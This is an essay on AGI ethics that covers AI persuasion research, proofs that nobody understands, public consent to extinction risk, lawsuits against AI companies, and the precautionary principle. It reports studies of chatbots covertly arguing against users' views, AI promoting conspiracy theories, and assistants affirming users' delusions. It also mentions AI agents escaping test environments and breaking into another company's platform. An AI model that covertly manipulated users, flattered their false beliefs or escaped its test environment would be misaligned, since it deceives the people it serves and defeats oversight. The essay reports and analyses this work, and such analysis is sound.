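Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing epistemic autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They still know where they are and can decide where to go. The most important skills are the ones people need to judge what they hear, such as noticing a contradiction or asking for evidence. Nobody tested those skills directly in the school, the clinics or the programming experiment. The programmers' results come closest, because the largest gap was in debugging, and someone who can't work out why a program fails has to trust that an AI's code works.

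### Steering what people believe

AI can already change minds better than elite human debaters, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people argue for political positions in nearly 19,000 online conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare in advance and earned bonuses for success. On a 100-point scale, the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

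Changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily reduce their autonomy. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A juror who changes her verdict because another juror shows her a mistake is still thinking for herself.

But the AI models seem to have won by giving people more reasons than they could check. The models wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Without those limits, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds to read and judge each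 one. People were also very bad at noticing which persuaders made false claims, and false claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as true ones.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

AI may also have fewer chances to persuade people in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked. After four weeks, some people's chatbots began secretly arguing against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely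 opinions vary), while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The secret arguments had little effect because people rarely talked to the chatbot about anything related to basic income.

Even a shift in opinion of 0.034 standard deviations could decide a close vote. If opinions followed a bell curve and the public were evenly split, a shift of that size would move about 1.4% of people to the other side. A company whose chatbot advised most of a country could swing a referendum that would otherwise end in a tie. However, it would have to run the campaign for weeks without a leak, and rival campaigns could do the same. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence so far that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has carried over to real politics.

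AI can steer people towards the truth or away from it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people trusted the AI more when it argued for the conspiracy. But telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try.

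A chatbot can distort someone's beliefs without anyone planning it. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about 0.076% of them, or one in 1,300. Often the chatbot was agreeing with something the user already believed, for instance that relatives and government agents were conspiring against them. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it because the words weren't really theirs.

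That is a small share, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like this. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed someone who slowly stopped making up her own mind over a year. Most worryingly, users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk higher than average. Kant would probably have expected this, since he thought people like a guide who saves them trouble. A company that trains its AI to earn high ratings may therefore make the problem worse without intending to.

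### Discoveries nobody understands

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 partly because AI now lets authors solve important open problems without understanding them. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, such authors would probably be unable to explain their result well or say what researchers should try next. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years. It lists 1,665 for 2027, even though it now limits each author to five.

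Authors must also put their names on their submissions, make the submissions public and record a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of them explains the work. They may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The rule encourages authors to understand their work but doesn't guarantee that they do, because reviewers don't have to watch the video and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

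Understanding matters even when a proof is correct, because an explanation often helps people solve the next problem and shows them when a method will fail. A result can still be useful without one. Aspirin relieved people's pain for over seventy years before anyone worked out how. But an explanation is also much of what mathematicians want from a proof, and a computer's assurance that a theorem is true doesn't give them one.

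People can also come to understand a proof after an AI has produced it. After OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof in autumn 2026 with several leading experts and GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson says in *Podcast about the Topic* that she was lecturing on it within weeks. The kind of AI system that helped her also makes it possible to publish proofs without understanding them.

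This works as long as there are enough experts. Suppose a team needs a month to understand one major proof, and the field has 20 teams. They can keep up if AI produces 10 major proofs a month, but if it produces 200, the backlog grows by 180 every month unless AI also gets much better at explaining its proofs. New proofs may also depend on earlier ones that nobody has studied, and eventually the experts might not know where to begin.

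### Writing, tutors and experts

People have long worried that new technology would weaken their thinking. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king tells the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful and give them the appearance of wisdom without the reality. He was partly right, since few people today can recite a long poem. But writing also let people compare arguments, check old claims and build on earlier work.

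The comparison with writing is encouraging but limited. A book stores the results of someone's reasoning, which the reader still has to follow, whereas an AI can do the reasoning and give her the conclusion. But Plato also complained that a written text can't answer questions, and an AI can. Whether an AI is better or worse than a book for the reader's mind depends largely on whether she asks it for conclusions or explanations.

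AI tutors could make people better at reasoning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better examinations on their own, though the study included only six doctors. AGI could give every child a patient tutor that identifies what she finds difficult. Millions of children who now have poor teachers, or none, might learn to think for themselves much better.

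But a good tutor makes students work, and they don't always want to. In the Turkish school, many students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. A child who can get the answer from one AI in a second may not spend twenty minutes getting hints from another, especially if she expects AGI to do any job she could train for.

Defenders of AGI can also point out that nobody reasons everything out alone. Most people believe that the Earth is billions of years old, but very few have dated a rock. Someone who refused to believe anything she hadn't checked would know very little. So epistemic autonomy must be compatible with relying on others, as long as people have reasons for their trust and can withdraw it.

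AGI could make it harder for people to think for themselves in two ways. First, people often decide whom to trust by comparing experts, and comparing AIs could be less useful. If three doctors each have a 10% chance of missing a disease, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. Three AI assistants based on the same model might all make the same mistake, so asking the second and third would add almost nothing. Second, when a human expert is wrong, other people usually understand the subject well enough to expose the mistake. If AGI knew things that no person understood, only another AI could expose its mistakes.

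Trust is also a poor basis for some beliefs. It seems fine to believe that a bridge is safe because an engineer said so, but much stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong only because an expert said so, without seeing why. If a machine that was always right about ethics told people not to eat meat, they might stop without caring about the animals.

### From assistants to AGI

None of these experiments involved AGI. The students used GPT-4 and the programmers GPT-4o, both much weaker than today's best models. The students had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and the programmers had 35 minutes. All of them had also learned to read, argue and solve problems before AI could do it for them. The experiments show that people can learn less when a machine does the work, and that the design of the machine matters, but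 we can't extrapolate from a few hours of use to a childhood with AGI.

AGI would also change the reasons for keeping these skills. Today's assistants make mistakes, so a programmer who can't debug will sometimes get stuck. If AGI hardly ever made mistakes, there would be much less practical reason to learn, and the case for learning would rest more on Kant's objection to living like a child. But people would still need good judgement to decide the important question of whether AGI still deserved their trust. If they lost that judgement, they might find it hard to notice, because noticing also requires judgement.

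The problems of practice and persuasion are a stronger argument for building AI differently than for not building AGI. Limited AI already causes both problems, so not building AGI wouldn't solve them. Designers can also do a lot about them. Giving students hints instead of answers prevented the harm in the Turkish school, and instructing AI to be accurate made it much less effective at spreading conspiracy theories. But such measures help only if the people who control the AI want to use them, and AGI would give those people far more influence than a chatbot does.

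Knowledge that nobody understands counts more directly against AGI, because the problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable. Developers could require AGI to explain its discoveries, but the shortest accurate explanation of some of them might take a person 20 years to follow. People would then have to choose between ignoring a discovery and using it without understanding it. They could reasonably use a drug they don't understand after testing it on patients, but adopting a constitution that way would be much riskier. This is a reason to develop AGI slowly enough for experts to keep up, though doing so would also delay new drugs.

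Even a well-designed assistant protects people's thinking only if they use it. Schools can give pupils a tutor that withholds the answers, because schools already decide how pupils learn. Adults can choose their own assistants, and ratings of Claude's conversations suggest many would choose one that agrees with them. A government could ban such assistants to protect people's judgement, but the ban would overrule their judgement about which assistant to use.

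## May developers take this risk on everyone's behalf?

A skydiver may take risks that nobody may impose on a stranger. So even if AGI were a good gamble for everyone alive, it might be wrong for a few companies to take it for them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares the companies to a taxi driver whose passenger is travelling with two close relatives. A bridge ahead starts to rise to let a ship through, and the driver asks whether to try to jump it. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes but have a 1% chance of ending in a crash that kills everyone in the car.

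Häggström wrote this in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences between Altman and the driver gave Altman more reason for restraint. First, nobody could say how likely GPT-5 was to cause a catastrophe. Second, GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it put eight billion lives at stake instead of four. Third, Altman asked hardly anyone for permission, whereas the driver asked his passengers.

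He is clearly right that the driver should ask, but the larger stakes could count for or against taking the risk. If everyone on Earth were offered a 1% risk of death to save five minutes, each would face the same bad bargain as the passengers. But the bargain depends on how much each person could gain, and AGI might offer decades of life. A woman who would refuse a 1% risk of death to save five minutes might accept it to cure her cancer. Even if a passenger urgently needed to reach a hospital, though, the driver would still have to ask before jumping the bridge.

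### The first nuclear test

Scientists have knowingly risked everyone's lives at least once. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether it could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and concluded that this was very unlikely. But their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

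Häggström says the test went ahead despite these doubts. But he dates the report to 1946, so the people who approved the test can't have read that sentence beforehand. They did know about the worry, because physicists had been calculating the risk since 1942. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that they would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths.

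Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed, and it released the model anyway. The physicists could at least answer their question by calculation, and we now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but nobody has equations that predict what a new AI system will do.

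The Trinity test also took place in secret during a world war, so its leaders could hardly have asked the public whether to take the risk. AI companies already announce their plans in blog posts, so secrecy doesn't prevent them from asking.

### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson called limits like Compton's a person's "Faust parameter", which he defined as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%, nearly 7,000 times Compton's limit. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction someone would accept from AI development. The two definitions can give different limits, because someone with little interest in quantum gravity might accept almost no risk for the answers but a good deal for a cure for ageing.

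The risk a person would accept, their Faust parameter, is different from the risk they think exists. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson estimates a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thinks it is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favours continuing with "extreme caution". Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well above 10%.

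Häggström also warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. If every release carries a 2% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98^n, which is 90% after five releases, 49% after 35 and 13% after 100. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, developers would have to keep the risk of each one below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The risks from different releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current safety methods don't work on powerful models, in which case the first powerful model kills everyone, and a 98% chance that they work on all of them. Then 35 releases are no riskier than one. The risks are probably partly independent, because models from the same company share many flaws, but each new model can also do things that earlier ones couldn't. If the danger grows with ability, surviving the first 34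 releases is only weak evidence that the 35th is safe.

People also differ in how much risk they will accept. If three climbers are roped together and would accept risks of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, the boldest can't simply lead the others up a route with a 2% risk. The developers of AGI are in a similar position, because the risk they take falls on everyone on Earth.

### Does everyone have to agree?

The complaint that nobody asked can be stated as an argument:

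1. It is wrong to put someone's life at serious risk without their consent.
2. Building AGI puts everyone's life at serious risk.
3. Almost nobody has consented to this.
4. So it is wrong to build AGI unless people consent.

Informed consent comes from medicine, where a surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation and the patient can refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Häggström discusses, argued that it doesn't transfer well to large engineering projects. If everyone affected has a veto, hardly any large project can go ahead. Suppose a new railway affects 5,000 people, each of whom has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to it. The chance that they all agree is less than 1%. But if a majority can decide for everyone, the people who voted against the railway can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to call this informed consent.

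It is also hard to inform people about the risks of AGI. A surgeon can use the records of past operations to tell a patient that two in a hundred people die during the procedure. AGI developers would have to say that the risk might be 1% or 50%, and that experts disagree about how to estimate it.

Aaronson objects that nobody asked the public before introducing the printing press, electric power or cars either. That is true, but people could respond to the harm those inventions did. Governments introduced speed limits and driving tests when cars killed pedestrians, but nobody would be left to pass such laws if AGI killed everyone.

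Cars kill more than a million people a year, yet most people don't think driving is wrong. So the first premise is too strong. Hansson has suggested a weaker rule, that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Lorries put a pedestrian at a small risk, but they also bring her food. AGI could pass this test if the risk were small and she could expect a real share of the benefits. It would fail if she faced the same chance of death as an AI company's shareholders but got almost nothing in return.

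Drivers also have to carry insurance so that they can compensate people they injure. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Even unlimited insurance could not compensate people for extinction.

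### What could people reasonably refuse?

Contractualism offers a test that doesn't require a vote. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists compare one person's objection with another's, and don't add up small benefits to many people. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, because no single viewer would lose nearly as much from the interruption as he would by waiting.

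Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk before or after the outcome is known. Judging afterwards seems too strict. Planes occasionally crash and kill someone on the ground, and her death is a far greater loss than a missed holiday. If her objection counted in full, nobody would be allowed to fly. Before the crash, though, her risk was tiny and she could have flown too, so she had little to object to.

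But judging a risk by people's chances beforehand can be too lenient. Suppose a hospital picked one person in a million by lottery for a fatal experiment, and the results saved a hundred others in every million. Everyone's chance of survival would rise before the lottery, yet the person picked would surely have a strong objection.

Before the outcome is known, whether AGI is a good bet for someone depends heavily on their age. Suppose it would give everyone 20 more years if it didn't kill them. A girl with 70 years left would gain on average only if the risk was below 1 − 70/90, or 22%. A man of 80 with eight years left would gain at any risk below 1 − 8/28, or 71%. At a risk of 40%, she would lose 16 years on average and he would gain about nine. If people added up the years, the gains of enough old men could outweigh her loss. Contractualists wouldn't allow this, because her objection to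 building AGI is stronger than any one man's objection to not building it.

People could also reject an early launch because a later one would be safer. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 20% to 7%. Waiting would give the girl about 12 more years on average, but the man would probably die before the launch, so he would lose about 14. Counting only years, his objection to waiting is slightly stronger than her objection to an early launch. Someone who thinks it is worse to die at 10 than at 88 would still side with the girl.

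Contractualism has trouble explaining why extinction is especially bad. Suppose a lamp in one stadium is certain to fall and kill one of 10,000 spectators, while in another stadium there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the roof will collapse and kill all 10,000. Each spectator faces the same risk, so their objections beforehand are equally strong. Judged by what is likely to happen, the lamp seems worse, because someone will die, while the roof will almost certainly hold. But most people would think a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. And if AGI caused extinction, the people who were never born couldn't object.

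Developers can't justify the risk by appealing to people's gratitude afterwards either. Most people would probably be glad that someone had built AGI if it succeeded, and nobody would be left to object if it failed. Developers would therefore hear only approval, whether the risk had been 1% or 90%.

### Is leaving people to die any different?

Bostrom's comparison between AGI and risky surgery suggests a reply. People who prevent AGI from being built would also be making a life-or-death decision for everyone without their consent, since many people might die whom AGI could have saved.

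This reply works against a universal veto. If a healthy woman can veto building AGI because it might kill her, a dying man whom it might save could claim a veto over not building it. If both had vetoes, every option would be forbidden.

Doctors avoid this problem by treating one option as the default. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the patient will die without the operation. The surgeon needs the patient's consent to cut her open, but nobody needs her consent for the disease, because nobody is giving it to her. Similarly, developers who launch a dangerous AGI create a new threat to people's lives, while people who decline to build it leave an existing one in place.

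That difference matters, but it doesn't always settle what to do. Suppose a forest fire is approaching a village, and a farmer could burn the dry grass in its path. The burn would probably save the village but might destroy it. He may have to decide alone if the fire is ten minutes away, but if it is a week away, he should call a meeting. Doctors likewise treat unconscious patients without consent because they can't ask them, though the patients' wishes still matter.

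Ageing is more like the fire that is a week away, because governments could consult people while researchers are still working on AGI. Ageing kills people every day, so a long delay could mean many more deaths. The deaths that AGI might prevent are a good reason to consult people soon, but they don't give developers the right to go ahead without asking.

### Asking the public

Häggström agrees that giving everyone a veto would go too far. He wants collective consent instead, and wrote in 2025 that this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In 2026, he said that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When a reader said he would accept a 1% risk for a much longer life and would seriously consider 20%, Häggström replied that people should at least be asked "before we set the world on fire".

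The best-known demand for public consent is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until it has "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

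Requiring both conditions makes sense. Scientists can judge whether a system is safe, but the authority to decide what risks people should run belongs to the public, which can't inspect the system itself. However, the statement doesn't specify how much public support would be enough or who would measure it. It also leaves companies free to build AGI as long as they stop short of superintelligence.

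The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults at the same time. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll also found that 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the unregulated development then under way. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because someone can want regulation and still want American companies to win a race.

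Newer polls also show that many Americans want AI to slow down:

- In a poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% of adults said that AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.
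- Half of voters said that AI is moving too fast in a September poll reported by Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*.
- According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68% of voters supported a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence.
- More than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence in a study reported by Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.
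- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

These results don't support the idea that the public has agreed to the risk, but they also don't show what risk people would accept. People can say "too fast" for many reasons. A truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders was worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Answering a pollster's question in ten seconds also isn't the kind of consent a patient gives after a long talk with a surgeon.

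Using AI isn't the same as consenting to the development of AGI. Aaronson notes that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT by early 2023, but most of them probably wanted help with writing or homework. People who have never used a chatbot would face the same risk of extinction as those who use one every day.

Defenders of the companies can point out that an elected government has allowed them to continue. President Trump favours rapid AI development and has encouraged companies to police themselves (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The government's permission gives the companies more democratic authority than they would have if they were breaking the law. But 67% of Americans disapprove of how Trump has handled AI, and Congress has never voted on whether companies may build AGI.

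In the elections of November 2026, Democrats who stress the need to regulate AI won back control of Congress, but the result can't be read as a referendum on AGI. According to "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026), AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, and much of the debate was about data centres. Häggström's conditions were closer to being met than in 2025, but voters still had no clear choice about what risk to accept.

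### Asking a judge

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They argue that the companies are endangering the public and violating California's law against unfair business practices.

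The complaint quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of extinction. It also describes harm to people who never agreed to take part in AI tests. In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments and broke into another company's platform, and OpenAI didn't find out for days. These incidents give the plaintiffs a better legal case than extinction alone would, because a court can examine harm that has already happened. But they were far less serious than extinction, so a judge could punish the companies for them without stopping all development.

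Other plaintiffs are asking for less. Florida wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want the company to prove that self-improving AI is aligned with human values before building it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

Courts often stop people from endangering their neighbours without a public vote, though it may seem undemocratic for one judge to make a decision that affects the whole world. If a factory's fumes are poisoning a street, one resident can sue, even if most of the town works there. A judge who halted development would be protecting people from a risk they hadn't accepted, and legislators could still decide later to allow it. A ruling for the companies would only mean that they hadn't broken California law, not that anyone had consented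 to the risk.

### Whose consent would be enough?

Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so even if they all voted for AGI, they couldn't consent for everyone else. A vote by all governments would cover more people, but many governments don't represent their citizens. A dictator might vote for AGI because it would help him stay in power. A worldwide referendum would avoid this problem, but nobody has ever held one. People also can't make an informed choice where the government controls the news.

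Even if 60% of the world voted to build AGI, more than three billion people would not have agreed to it. A majority may tax people who voted against the tax, but most democracies don't let a majority vote to kill a minority. Building AGI falls somewhere between these cases, because the people who voted for it would run the same risk of extinction as everyone else. That gives them a reason to be careful, but they might gain much more than the people they outvoted.

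Nearly 30% of people are under 18 and can't vote, although they have the most years to lose. Adults would have to decide for them whether to accept the risk of building AGI. Parents may consent to a dangerous operation on a child who would otherwise die, but not to one on a healthy child solely to benefit her grandfather. A risk from AGI that a grandfather would gladly accept could be far too high for his healthy ten-year-old granddaughter.

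People who haven't been born yet can't consent either. Someone could represent them, as a trustee looks after money for a child. This trustee would probably accept some risk from AGI if AGI protected humanity from other dangers, but would have no reason to hurry for the sake of people who are old today.

Consent would also have to be more than a single vote. A patient can change her mind at any time before an operation, and agreeing to one operation doesn't mean agreeing to 35. If people approved a first AGI with a 2% risk, developers would need to ask again before building a more powerful one. Once developers launched a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, it would be too late for people to refuse.

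## Does precaution forbid building AGI?

The precautionary principle is a family of policy rules based on the common intuition that it is better to be safe than sorry. Under these rules, grave but uncertain threats can justify restraint before anyone has proved harm. German governments adopted an early version in the 1970s. Asbestos shows why people wanted such rules, because by the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was too late to protect many of the people who had breathed it in.

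Someone could use the principle against AGI as follows:

1. If an activity might cause a catastrophe that nobody could undo, people should not go ahead until they have good evidence that it is safe.
2. Building AGI might cause such a catastrophe.
3. Nobody has good evidence that it is safe.
4. So people should not build AGI until they do.

### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It bars them from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective environmental measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A similar rule for AGI would exclude the bad argument that governments should leave AI companies alone until someone proves that AGI is dangerous. It wouldn't stop anyone from building AGI, because a government could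 comply by requiring a cheap safety test.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak versions but thinks they state a truism. People buy smoke alarms without being certain their house will catch fire. But the truism still needs stating, because in a 1998 poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly steps against global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem.

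Strong versions of the precautionary principle go much further. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued the Wingspread Statement, which calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Sunstein also quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that governments should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". That rule would forbid building AGI today, because nobody has such evidence.

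Klotz uses the precautionary principle to argue that developers must show that AGI's risks are manageable, though he doesn't think it requires a ban. But the wording he relies on is close to that of the Rio Declaration, which doesn't assign the burden of proof. His conclusion needs wording more like the Wingspread Statement's, which puts that burden on those who propose an activity.

### Doom and bliss

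The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early defence of strong precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought that when everything is at stake, people should give forecasts of doom more weight than forecasts of bliss, because humanity can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Similarly, a farmer shouldn't risk all her seed on a promising new crop, because one failed harvest would leave her with nothing to plant.

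Jonas also wrote that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. It would therefore be unfair to mock people for warning of a disaster that didn't happen. Programmers spent years correcting software that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the danger had been a myth. If safety research made AGI harmless, people might decide that its danger had been a myth too.

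One objection is that people who always favour evidence of harm will end up with false beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the reply that scientists aim to find out what is true, while regulators aim to prevent harm. A regulator can act on a warning without believing it, just as most people check when a smoke alarm goes off, even though they think someone has probably burnt the toast.

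A more serious problem is that people can also forecast doom if AGI isn't built. A war or an engineered disease might destroy humanity, and AGI might have prevented it. If any plausible forecast of doom were decisive, Jonas's rule would count against both building AGI and not building it.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein makes this objection to strong versions in general. He says the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because every option carries some risk. A government that demands long trials of new drugs protects patients from harmful ones, but other patients die waiting for drugs that work. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic may make tap water so expensive that people dig their own wells, which can contain even more arsenic.

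A rule against any option that might lead to billions of deaths seems to forbid both building AGI and not building it. Building it might kill everyone, but if nobody builds it, everyone now alive will die of something else.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they mind losing what they have more than missing out on something better, and because they tend to assume that nature is benign. Ageing is natural and familiar, and people have never had the longer lives that AGI might bring, so they easily overlook that benefit. People also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. That could make them overestimate the risk from AI, which has featured in many films, but it could also make them underestimate the risk of human extinction, which nobody has ever seen.

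One could reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks this reply fails because the principle's main purpose is to justify regulation, and a government that regulates is also acting. He is right about governments, but the reply still works for a company that decides not to build AGI.

A better reply is that humanity would end if AGI killed everyone, whereas people who die of old age are succeeded by their children and grandchildren. A rule against risking extinction would therefore count against a dangerous launch without treating ordinary deaths as an equal threat. People who take the person-affecting view will find this reply less convincing.

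### When is the worst case decisive?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) avoids Sunstein's objection by applying the principle only in special circumstances. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. On its own this is a poor rule. Suppose one investment pays £7 or £6 and another pays £15 or £5. Someone following maximin would choose the first because its worst payout is £1 higher, even though the second could pay more than twice as much.

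Gardiner borrows three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls that make maximin more sensible. People must have no reliable information about the probabilities. They must care little about what they could gain above the minimum that caution guarantees. And the options that caution rules out must have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner later added that the threat must be realistic.

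**Unknown probabilities.** AGI largely meets this condition. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nobody knows whether people could control AGI or survive it. Experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty, but Gardiner requires only that people have good reason to doubt such estimates.

The philosopher Greg Bognar suggests treating all outcomes as equally likely when nobody knows the odds. But the resulting probabilities depend on how people count the outcomes. If they count only success and catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is 50%. If they split catastrophe into extinction, permanent tyranny and disempowerment, the risk rises to 75%, though they have learned nothing new about AGI.

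**Little interest in further gains.** AGI fits this condition worst. Gardiner thinks climate change meets it because stabilising emissions would cost only about 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that this would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. Comfortable people may care just as little about getting richer through AGI, but people with incurable cancer and those who love them care enormously about a cure it might help find.

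The condition is easier to meet if the precaution is a short delay, because most people would still receive the gains, or if limited AI could provide most of those gains.

Extinction is surely an intolerable worst case, but maximin favors not building AGI only if that option guarantees something better. It doesn't, since a war or a pandemic might still destroy humanity. If extinction is the worst outcome of both options, maximin favors neither. People would then have to ask which option makes extinction more likely, which requires the probabilities they were trying to do without.

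**A realistic threat.** The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle agree that the threat must be realistic, even though they disagree about much else. Otherwise, people would have to guard against every disaster anyone could imagine. Catastrophe from AGI seems realistic enough. Thousands of researchers take it seriously, and AI systems have already broken into real companies' computers during tests. Nobody has shown that an AI could defeat humanity, but this condition doesn't require proof.

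So Gardiner's version doesn't clearly forbid building AGI, mainly because many people have so much to gain. It makes a stronger case for a short delay. Steel objects that the version is arguably trivial, because nearly everyone will accept a precaution that is sure to prevent catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, without needing a principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also denies that Gardiner has found the core of people's intuitions about caution, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation captures them better.

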